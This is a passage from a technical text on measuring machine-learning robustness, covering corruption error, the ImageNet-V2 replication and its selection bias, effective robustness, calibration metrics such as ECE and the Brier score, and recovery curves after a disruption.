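| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| Constant answer | 99.9% | 129 | 0 |

Averaged over all the corruptions, AlexNet misclassifies 79% of the damaged pictures and ResNet-50 about 61%. ResNet-50 is better on both clean and damaged pictures, but corruption raises its error rate by 37 points, compared with 35 for AlexNet, which is why its relative mCE is above 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from scores like these that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two generations of networks. That conclusion depends on subtracting error rates; a ratio would have shown clear progress, because AlexNet keeps 37% of its correct answers under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps 51%.

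The constant classifier gets the best possible relative mCE, because it has no accuracy to lose. The ordinary mCE does put it last.

Subtraction also makes the choice of reference model matter more. AlexNet loses only 17 points of accuracy under JPEG compression, and dividing by this small number inflates the other models' scores. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 229 on that corruption, which raises its relative mCE from 110 to 118.

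mCE does only moderately well on the accuracy check, because networks with similar clean errors mostly have similar mCE scores. DenseNet-121 is an exception. It is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but clearly better on damaged ones, and a buyer who looked only at clean accuracy would miss that.

### The ImageNet-V2 replication

Real data change in ways nobody has specified, unlike pictures to which software has added the same fog. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to produce the mildest natural shift they could. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible.

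For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs from the same source as the original, Flickr, and from a similar upload period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who picked it is its selection frequency, and a low value suggests that the picture is confusing or wrongly labelled. The researchers then built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 pictures, by sampling ten per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

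Every model did worse on it, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test pictures. In that case the newest models should have gained little on fresh pictures. But the order of the models barely changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

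The slope was above 1, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably a little harder. To see how much the selection rule mattered, they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidate pictures.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
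|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original test set averaged 0.71 in the same experiment, so none of the three looked harder than the original. All contained correctly labelled pictures, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points, about the same as the range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

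The matching rule had a problem, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of what share of people in general would pick a picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. If someone tosses 1,024 fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, about one will pass. That coin will look just like a two-headed one, though ten more tosses would probably produce a tail.

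The Flickr candidates included many doubtful pictures, while the original ImageNet pictures had already been filtered. A Flickr picture with a score of 0.75 from ten workers was therefore more likely to have scored too high by chance, and an ImageNet picture with the same score was more likely to have scored too low. As a result, matching pictures by score put harder ones into the new set. In a simplified model, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new set has the intended mix of selection frequencies and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool, where *n* is the number of workers per picture and α and β describe the pool. With α = β = 2, the share is 71% for ten workers and 91% for forty.

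Engstrom and colleagues then showed both test sets to new workers, forty per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the ImageNet-V2 pictures, so the new set, which had previously scored slightly higher, now scored lower. Reweighting the new set to match the old one on these better measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remains even with forty workers, and two methods of correcting for it reduced the drop to 4.6 and 3.6 points. On the last estimate, 3.6 points plus or minus 1.5, the selection procedure accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 69%.

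The new workers were better paid and more carefully screened than the earlier ones, which might have affected the comparison, but the bias also appears in the data Recht and colleagues collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if their explanation is right. The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real shift or from tuning to the old test, and differences between workers might account for some of them. The correction also weakens the argument against tuning, because the slope falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, which is no longer clearly above 1.

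Both teams think models do worse on harder pictures, but they disagree about whether the two test sets were equally hard. The second set of measurements shows that they were not, so most of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 comes from the experimental set-up. This artefact hardly affects the ranking of the models, but it would mislead somebody who compared one model's ImageNet score with another's ImageNet-V2 score, or who quoted the drop as the accuracy that models lose on new data.

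### Effective robustness

The straight line gives testers something to compare a model with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

ρ(*f*) = shifted accuracy of *f* − β(original accuracy of *f*)

where β is a line fitted to models with no special robustness training. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, a model with 67.7% on the original test should get 55% on the new one. If it gets 60%, its effective robustness is +5 points. A loss common to all models shifts the line as well, so the selection bias in ImageNet-V2 should have little effect on this metric.

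Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that, on four newly collected test sets, most techniques meant to increase robustness left models on or near the line. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and even they were only 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points above the line. A model trained on the same 300 million pictures as the last of these was 0.23 points below it, so more data did not always help. Robustness to synthetic changes, including the corruptions behind mCE, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. This counts against mCE as a guide to real use, although testing on photographs from Flickr is still some way from a field test.

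A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a worse choice. On one collection of neighbouring video frames, where each set is scored by its worst frame, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests, and the line predicts low shifted accuracy for a model with low standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is shifted accuracy after an intervention minus shifted accuracy before it, and ask for both measures to be positive.

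Effective robustness also depends on the shape of the fitted line. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7 points. For the constant "frog" classifier, which scores 10% on both tests, this line predicts an impossible accuracy of −56%, giving it an effective robustness of +66 points. Taori and colleagues keep predictions between 0 and 100% by fitting the line to logits, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). A logit line through two of the CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracies fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and from 85.6% to 73.1%, predicts 7.6% for the frog classifier, which still gives it an effective robustness of +2.4 points. Both models are far above 10% accuracy, so the metric should only be used within the accuracy range of the models used to fit the line.

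### Why the models form a line, and when they don't

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on original and shifted data. A line fitted to the two accuracies explained 99.6% of the variation between models for ImageNet-V2. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region. Longer training, more data of the same kind or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

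Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which such a line could arise. Give every picture a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every model a skill *s*. If the chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, then

accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy gives a linear function of skill, so the transformed accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. If σ = 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a model with skill 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, and that of a model with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 85.6%. The weaker model loses about twice as many percentage points from the same change in the pictures, so comparing raw drops can mislead even when the models differ only in skill.

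Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on new data. In pictures of breast tissue from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. A line fitted to such results would predict little, and effective robustness, which is measured from that line, would mostly reflect scatter. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures. This supports their theory that the line depends partly on how the shift changes the correlations within the data.

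The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer. For example, a fraud detector might learn more real fraud patterns as it trains, but also memorise mislabelled payments by their meaningless terminal codes. With more training, its accuracy could rise on payments from the bank's old terminals but fall on payments from new ones. A bank that chose its detector by accuracy on old payments would then pick one that does worse once the terminals are replaced.

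### Which test set counts as the original

Drawing the line also requires choosing an "original" test set, and the choice is no longer obvious when models learn from different data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Early studies measured very high effective robustness for CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the size of the training set as the cause, because training on random subsets of the same data changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

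How robust a model looks depends partly on which test set is used as the original. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the original test set was drawn from YFCC.

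For example, suppose both models classify 60% of the shifted pictures correctly, and the line predicts that accuracy on them will be ten points lower than on the original test.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | YFCC accuracy | Effective robustness, ImageNet as original | Effective robustness, YFCC as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 0 | +20 |
| Trained on YFCC | 50% | 70% | +20 | 0 |

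Each model shows positive effective robustness because it does badly on a test that doesn't match its training. Shi and colleagues correct for this by predicting shifted accuracy from accuracy on both original tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. In the example, a plane that averages the two accuracies predicts 60% for both models, so both have an effective robustness of zero.

One study tried the method on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. On one replication of the CIFAR-10 test set, the ImageNet models' accuracy averaged 3.91 points above the prediction based on the original CIFAR-10 test alone, but only 0.56 points above the prediction based on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. Using both tests also reduced the typical prediction error from 2.22 points to 0.95. CLIP's advantage also shrank with this method. However, the method requires a test set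 for each training source, and fitting the prediction surface for more than two sources would require training many more models.

### When the shifted data may be in the training set

The idea of an original test set is even harder to apply to foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Sketches of animals are a shift for a model trained only on photographs, but perhaps not for one trained on much of the internet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on differently filtered data. Effective robustness on sketches and other artistic renderings changed strongly with the filtering, but it hardly changed on natural photographs, which the filter did not remove. A high score on sketches may therefore show only that the training data contained similar pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence*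 (2026) argues more generally that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when users' goals or ways of interacting with it change.

For language models, the same book treats prompts, answer formats, scoring rules and judges as parts of the test distribution. On this view, replacing an automated judge also counts as a distribution shift, even if the questions stay the same.

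*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested foundation models for tables of data on credit, childhood lead exposure and voting records. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Models pretrained on real tables tended to have the highest scores on shifted data, but they also had the largest average gap between original and shifted scores, about 0.019. Ranking models by this gap would penalize those that tend to do best on shifted data, just as the relative mCE penalizes ResNet-50.

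Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer trained on the test data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) noted that OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, so readers had to trust the company's own check for overlap. Statistical tests for detecting benchmark questions in a training set can't yet replace access to the data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) examined three of these tests. One raised false alarms when the suspect questions and the comparison questions came from different distributions. Another lacked statistical power at the size of a normal benchmark, and the third gave signals too coarse to verify a particular test set. A bank with its own records can more simply test a model on payments made after its training ended, since they cannot have been in the training data.

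## Calibration and how it holds up when the data change

A fall in accuracy after a shift does less damage if the model's confidence falls too, because the bank can then send doubtful payments to a human reviewer. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. They found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a simple five-layer network's nearly matched.

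The usual metric is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of successes:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(*b*) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(*b*) is the average confidence in the bin. Zero is the best score. An image classifier's answer usually counts as right if the class with the highest confidence is the correct one. For a fraud detector, it is simpler to compare the stated probability of fraud with the share of payments that turn out to be fraudulent.

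The bank also needs scores that separate frauds from legitimate payments, a property called discrimination. AUROC (called ROC-AUC in the previous section) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, counting ties as one half.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. If group *k* contains the *n*_k payments with stated probability *p*_k, *o*_k is the group's actual fraud rate and *o* is the overall rate (the base rate), then

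Brier = Σ (*n*_k/*N*)(*p*_k − *o*_k)² − Σ (*n*_k/*N*)(*o*_k − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second grows as the groups' fraud rates move away from the base rate, so it measures discrimination. The last term depends only on the data.

Suppose four detectors check ten payments, three of which are frauds. Three of the detectors flag the same five payments, including all the frauds, but assign them different probabilities. The fourth assigns every payment the base rate of fraud.

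| Stated probability (suspicious / other) | ECE | Squared calibration error | Discrimination term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.120 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 0.170 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.205 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

ECE fails the trivial-system check because the constant detector ties for the best score. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, make the same point about a classifier that answers 0.5 for every picture in a set of half cats and half dogs. AUROC scores the constant detector below the other three, but it scores those three equally because it depends only on the order of the payments. The Brier score ranks the four sensibly, but the last two have nearly the same score for different reasons, so it is worth reporting its terms separately.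 Brier scores are also not comparable between datasets with different fraud rates. If 1% of payments were frauds, a detector that always stated 0.01 would have a Brier score of 0.0099.

### Too few cases, or too few bins

Suppose a model gives 500 answers with confidences just above and just below 0.8, and every confidence is exactly right. The tester sorts them into ten bins of 50. Few bins will have exactly 40 successes, and the average miss is about

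√(2 · 0.8 · 0.2 / (π · 50)) = 0.045

ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel. The perfectly calibrated model therefore gets an ECE of about 0.045 by chance. With 100 bins of five answers, its ECE would be 0.13, and with a single bin of 500 it would be 0.014.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with more realistic confidences. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed the pattern of a real CIFAR-10 network, and measured ECE with the usual 15 equal-width bins. Across a million simulated samples of 200 answers, the measured ECE was systematically large. In another simulation, a tester needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a true calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 could reliably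 detect only errors above 10%.

Fewer bins reduce this chance error but can hide real calibration errors. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model with 450 answers at a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at 0.58, all right. Both values fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is therefore 0.003, but it would be 0.465 with a separate bin for each value.

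Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For any fixed set of bins, some data give a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also measured the calibration error of a recalibrated ImageNet network. With 15 bins they estimated it at about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that. A reported ECE may therefore be too high because the sample is small or too low because the bins are wide, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

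### Better estimates from the same bins

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction that meteorologists had already used. For a bin with *n* answers, confidence *s* and observed success rate *ŷ*, the corrected squared error is

(*s* − *ŷ*)² − *ŷ*(1 − *ŷ*) / (*n* − 1)

If 43 of 50 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0036, the correction is 0.0025 and 0.0011 remains. If exactly 40 are right, the result is −0.0033. No real squared error is negative, but the negative results have to stay in the sum so that the average for a calibrated model is zero. With the correction, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 takes about ten times as many cases, compared with a hundred times for the uncorrected estimate. The correction does nothing about errors that cancel inside a bin,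 and it applies to squared error, so the result isn't directly comparable with published ECEs.

Nixon and colleagues recommend adaptive bins, which all hold the same number of answers. Most networks are very confident most of the time, so if bins are equally wide, nearly all the answers fall into one or two of them. In the example with 450 wrong answers, two adaptive bins would give an ECE of 0.42, close to the 0.465 from separate bins. But an adaptive bin has to be very wide where answers are sparse, so it mixes answers with quite different confidences.

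Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of bins automatically with a "sweep", which starts with few bins and adds more as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next. This assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. If we swap the confidences in the planted-answer check, so that the 450 wrong answers have 0.58 and the 550 right ones 0.52, that assumption fails. With two bins the success rate falls from 100% to 10%, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and reports an error of 0.003, even though the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Roelofs and colleagues also explicitly assume that shifts between data splits are negligible, so their estimator is least trustworthy on data that have shifted.

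### A small change can make the error jump

ECE has another defect, which more data can't fix: a tiny change in confidence can change it a lot. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.5 to one success and one failure, its ECE is zero. If it instead assigns 0.5 − δ to the success and 0.5 + δ to the failure, each value forms its own group, and the ECE becomes 0.5 + δ. With δ = 0.01, changing each confidence by just 0.01 raises the ECE from 0 to 0.51.

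The jump also occurs when the change improves the predictions. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) raise the prediction for the success to 0.5 + δ and lower the prediction for the failure to 0.5 − δ. With δ = 0.01, AUROC rises from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, but the ECE goes from 0 to 0.49. If the predictions are sorted into equally wide bins, the jump depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number keeps both predictions in the middle bin and gives an ECE of zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives an ECE of about one half.

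*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) traces the problem with expected calibration error (ECE) to how it compares distributions. ECE equals the total variation distance between the actual distribution of prediction-outcome pairs and the distribution that would result if the predictions were true probabilities. That distance works well for separate categories but badly for continuous values, because it treats 0.50 and 0.51 as no more alike than 0 and 1.

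Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is only δ, since moving both answers back to 0.5 is enough. The distance depends on the inputs as well as on the confidences and outcomes, and there is no obvious way to compute it efficiently. Any metric that uses only confidences and outcomes can approximate it at best up to a square.

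The interval calibration error proposed by Błasiok and colleagues is never below the true distance from calibration and never above its square root, so a value of 0.1 means the true distance is between 0.01 and 0.1. To get this guarantee, the tester has to randomize the width and position of the bins and add the average width to the result. For testers who want to keep ordinary bins, Błasiok and colleagues suggest shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and also adding the average width. With ten bins, that adds 0.1, which is more than many of the errors that testers want to measure.

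The smooth calibration error avoids bins. It is the largest possible average of weight × (outcome − confidence), where the weights lie between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the confidence does. Answers at 0.49 and 0.51 must therefore have nearly equal weights, so their opposite errors mostly cancel. The result is (0.5 + δ) · δ, or 0.0051 for δ = 0.01. ECE is 0.51 because it allows unrelated weights at the two confidences.

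Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, is a related metric that averages the gaps between outcome and confidence over neighbouring confidences. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it automatically sets the width of the neighbourhood to equal the resulting error, so the tester does not have to choose it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that its accompanying plots omit sharpness, roughly the information that predictions carry beyond the base rate, which makes some recalibration methods hard to compare. A detector that always outputs the true base rate gets a perfect result on all these metrics because it is calibrated.

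### Metrics that reward dishonest forecasts

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can get a worse calibration score by reporting them than by reporting something else. Suppose two payments have fraud probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster who reports these values has an expected ECE of 0.48. One who reports 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero when exactly one payment is fraudulent, which happens 52% of the time, and 0.5 otherwise, so the expected ECE is 0.24. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecaster first, with an expected score of 0.24 against 0.25.

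*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that this weakness is general. Under ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error and a version of the distance from calibration, replacing honest predictions with their average never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. A supplier who tunes a model for any of these metrics therefore has a reason to report averaged predictions instead of honest ones.

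A calibration measure is truthful if an honest forecaster can expect to do at least as well as any other. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examined the existing measures and found none that was truthful and also met its other criteria, such as giving small errors to good forecasts and large ones to bad forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) reports that under one of them, U-calibration, an honest forecaster's total error over *T* events can grow at least as fast as √*T*, while a strategic forecaster's stays below a constant. As a truthful alternative, it names the 2024 paper's variant of smooth calibration error, which is computed on a random subset of the events.

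Truthful metrics matter most when suppliers can tune their systems for the test. They protect less against useless systems. Truthfulness only requires that an honest forecaster score no worse than one who always predicts the base rate, so the two may still get the same score.

### Whether rankings survive a change of estimator

Engineers often use ECE to choose a recalibration method, which adjusts a model's confidences after training. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number *T*. With two classes and *T* = 2, it turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the success rate observed in its bin, and isotonic regression maps confidences to success rates using a step curve that never falls.

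Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked them with 32 variants of the calibration error. The variants differed in the type of bins, whether they used absolute or squared gaps, whether they treated each class separately, and which predictions they counted. Four variants, including ordinary ECE, used equally wide bins, counted only the top prediction and pooled the classes. Temperature scaling came first under all four. Changing only the bins, to adaptive ones, moved it to fifth in all four cases. A class-by-class form of histogram binning went from first to last when squared gaps replaced absolute ones.

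Some of this is probably noise. The two forms of histogram binning had ECEs of 0.007 and 0.013 on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. In the simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, even an error of 0.02 was hard to detect with that many images. Some of it also comes from comparing different quantities, since a metric that covers every class is stricter than one that covers only the top answer. Adaptive bins made the ranking less sensitive to the number of bins. The average rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.59 with adaptive bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins.

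Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods (histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression) on ten networks. Choosing the method with the lowest standard ECE gave the same result as using an estimate of the true calibration error for three networks, while choosing by the sweep did so for seven. This favours the sweep, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate came from fitted curves that assume, as the sweep does, that accuracy always rises with confidence.

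The main evidence on the other side comes from Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. They measured three CIFAR networks and several ImageNet networks with up to 100 bins. The same CIFAR network was the best calibrated throughout. On ImageNet, ordinary ECE, smooth ECE and a version that adds random noise to the model's scores gave nearly identical values. They conclude that ECE's theoretical defects may not matter much for real networks, though they don't claim their evaluation is comprehensive.

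These results can be reconciled because the studies compared different things. Chidambaram and colleagues compared networks as their developers had released them, and changed only the bins or the smoothing. Nixon and colleagues compared methods that had already removed most of the error, and also changed what counted as error. Chidambaram and colleagues found nearly the same ECE on CIFAR with one bin as with a hundred. With one bin, ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so these networks were probably wrong in the same direction at most levels of confidence, in which case the choice of bins hardly matters. That choice is much more likely to change the ranking of models whose errors are small or partly cancel. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies, including *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), in which changing the number of bins changed which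 of two models seemed better calibrated.

Software can also change how a metric is calculated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that static calibration error is defined to treat each class separately, but a widely used implementation pools the classes. Two teams can therefore report a metric with the same name but calculate it differently.

### When the data shift

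Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to recalibrate a model come from the same distribution as the data it will be used on. When Ovadia, Nado and colleagues wrote *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* in 2019, they knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods without that assumption, so they built a benchmark that tracks both accuracy and calibration as the data shift. Both are necessary because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The ResNet-50 network from the previous section classifies about 76% of clean pictures correctly and about 39% of corrupted ones. If it were calibrated on clean pictures and its average confidence fell only half as far as its accuracy, its ECE on the corrupted ones would be at least 0.18.

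Temperature scaling can't prevent this unless somebody adjusts *T*. Suppose a two-class model states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer and is right 75% of the time. Dividing its logits by *T* = 2 lowers the stated confidence to 0.75, which matches its accuracy. If a shift then cuts its accuracy to 60%, the right *T* is about 5.4, and keeping *T* = 2 leaves a calibration error of 0.15. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* studied models both with and without temperature scaling, since a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between them. A tester can do the same on shifted data, but should say whether *T* was fitted on the old data or the new, because users would still have had the old value on the day of the shift.

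A change in the base rate can worsen calibration without affecting discrimination. Suppose 1% of payments are frauds. A detector assigns a fraud probability of 0.5 to 2% of payments, half of them frauds, and 0 to the rest. Then the fraud rate rises to 3%, but individual frauds and legitimate payments look the same as before. The odds of fraud are now 3.06 times as high, so 75% of the payments assigned 0.5 are frauds. AUROC doesn't change. ECE rises only from 0 to 0.01, because the detector still correctly assigns 0 to 96% of payments. The bank would see a very low ECE even though suspicious payments were 1.5 times as likely to be frauds as the detector predicted. The largest gap in any bin, which Guo and colleagues call the maximum calibration error, is 0.25 and reveals the problem, but it is very sensitive to chance when bins are small.

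Recalibration on new data can correct a classifier's confidences, but it does not restore lost discrimination. Kumar and colleagues note that it needs few labelled cases because it adjusts only a handful of numbers. Some of the tissue classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested were right about half the time at a new hospital. If their scores no longer separated the two kinds of tissue, and the kinds were equally common, perfect recalibration would give every picture a confidence of 0.5. The ECE would then be zero even though the classifier could not tell the two kinds apart. A buyer who sees a low ECE after a shift should therefore ask for AUROC or the Brier terms on the same data.

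### Stated and token-based confidence

A language model can provide a confidence estimate in at least two ways. A user can ask it for a percentage, or a tester can read the probability the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. Agents can also estimate their chance of completing a task.

Token probabilities are continuous, so the tester needs bins or smoothing, which have the defects described above. In free text, several wordings of the same answer also share its probability, so each wording looks less certain than the answer is. Stated percentages may take only a few round values. The tester can then treat each value as its own bin and use the corrected estimator of Kumar and colleagues without averaging over different confidence levels. However, the same model may give different percentages when the request is worded differently, so the wording is part of the set-up.

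A made-up example shows how stated and token-based confidence can differ in calibration when the data change. A model's stated confidence is 90% on each of 1,000 familiar questions, and 900 of its answers are right, so its stated confidence has an ECE of zero. On 1,000 new questions, its stated confidence is still 90% each time, but only 700 answers are right. Its token-based confidence on the new questions is 95% for 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 65% for the other 500, of which 250 are right.

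| Confidence on the new questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Token-based | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The stated confidence also had an AUROC of 0.50 on the familiar questions, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones there either, and its perfect ECE did not show this. On the new questions, a user who accepts only answers with a token-based confidence of 0.95 keeps half the answers, and 90% of those are right. With the stated confidence, the user can only accept all the answers, of which 70% are right, or none.

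## Recovery after a disruption

Robust accuracy, corruption error and calibration error describe a model at one moment, before or after its inputs change. Resilience also depends on whether and how quickly the model recovers. Two fraud detectors may both lose ten points of accuracy when customers start paying by phone, but one may recover within a week while the other still makes the extra mistakes a year later.

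*Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) defines resilience for models facing an attacker who keeps inventing new attacks. A defence is resilient if it loses only a limited amount of performance when a new attack appears and then produces an updated model within a set time Δt. Under this definition, robustness is resilience at a single time.

### Measures from a performance curve

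Let *Q*(*t*) be a system's performance at time *t*, such as its accuracy on that day, and *Q*₀ its normal level. A disruption at time zero pushes the curve down, and repairs may bring it back up. Testers can read five main measures from the curve:

- Depth of the drop: *Q*₀ minus the lowest value of *Q*(*t*).
- Time to detect: the time from the disruption until a person or a monitoring program notices it.
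- Time to recover: the time from the disruption until performance reaches a chosen level, such as 95% of *Q*₀, and stays there.
- Recovered level: the performance at which the system settles afterwards, often as a share of *Q*₀.
- Lost area: the area between the normal level and the curve, up to the end of a time window *T*, or

*L*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ (*Q*₀ − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

The lost-area measure comes from earthquake engineering. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, rated the quality of a community's infrastructure from 0 to 100% and measured the area between full quality and the actual quality curve over time. For a classifier, this area is measured in accuracy-days. If a bank's classifier checks 10,000 payments a day, a loss of 1.5 accuracy-days means the disruption caused 15,000 additional mistakes.

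Some engineers measure recovery time from the disruption, and others measure it from detection. If a data feed breaks, nobody notices for 20 hours, and the repair takes one hour, the recovery time is 21 hours by the first measure and one hour by the second.

The curve also doesn't show damage that hasn't affected performance yet. Ford, Carvalho and colleagues, in *Toward Metrics for Cyber Resilience*, give the example of a group of redundant generators. When one fails, another takes over and the output stays level, but the system now has one fewer spare for the next failure.

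### The time window and the recovery target

Suppose systems A and B both have a normal accuracy of 0.9. System A's accuracy falls by 0.3 and recovers in a straight line over ten days, so it loses ½ × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 accuracy-days. System B's accuracy falls by only 0.1 but never recovers, so its total loss grows by 0.1 accuracy-days every day.

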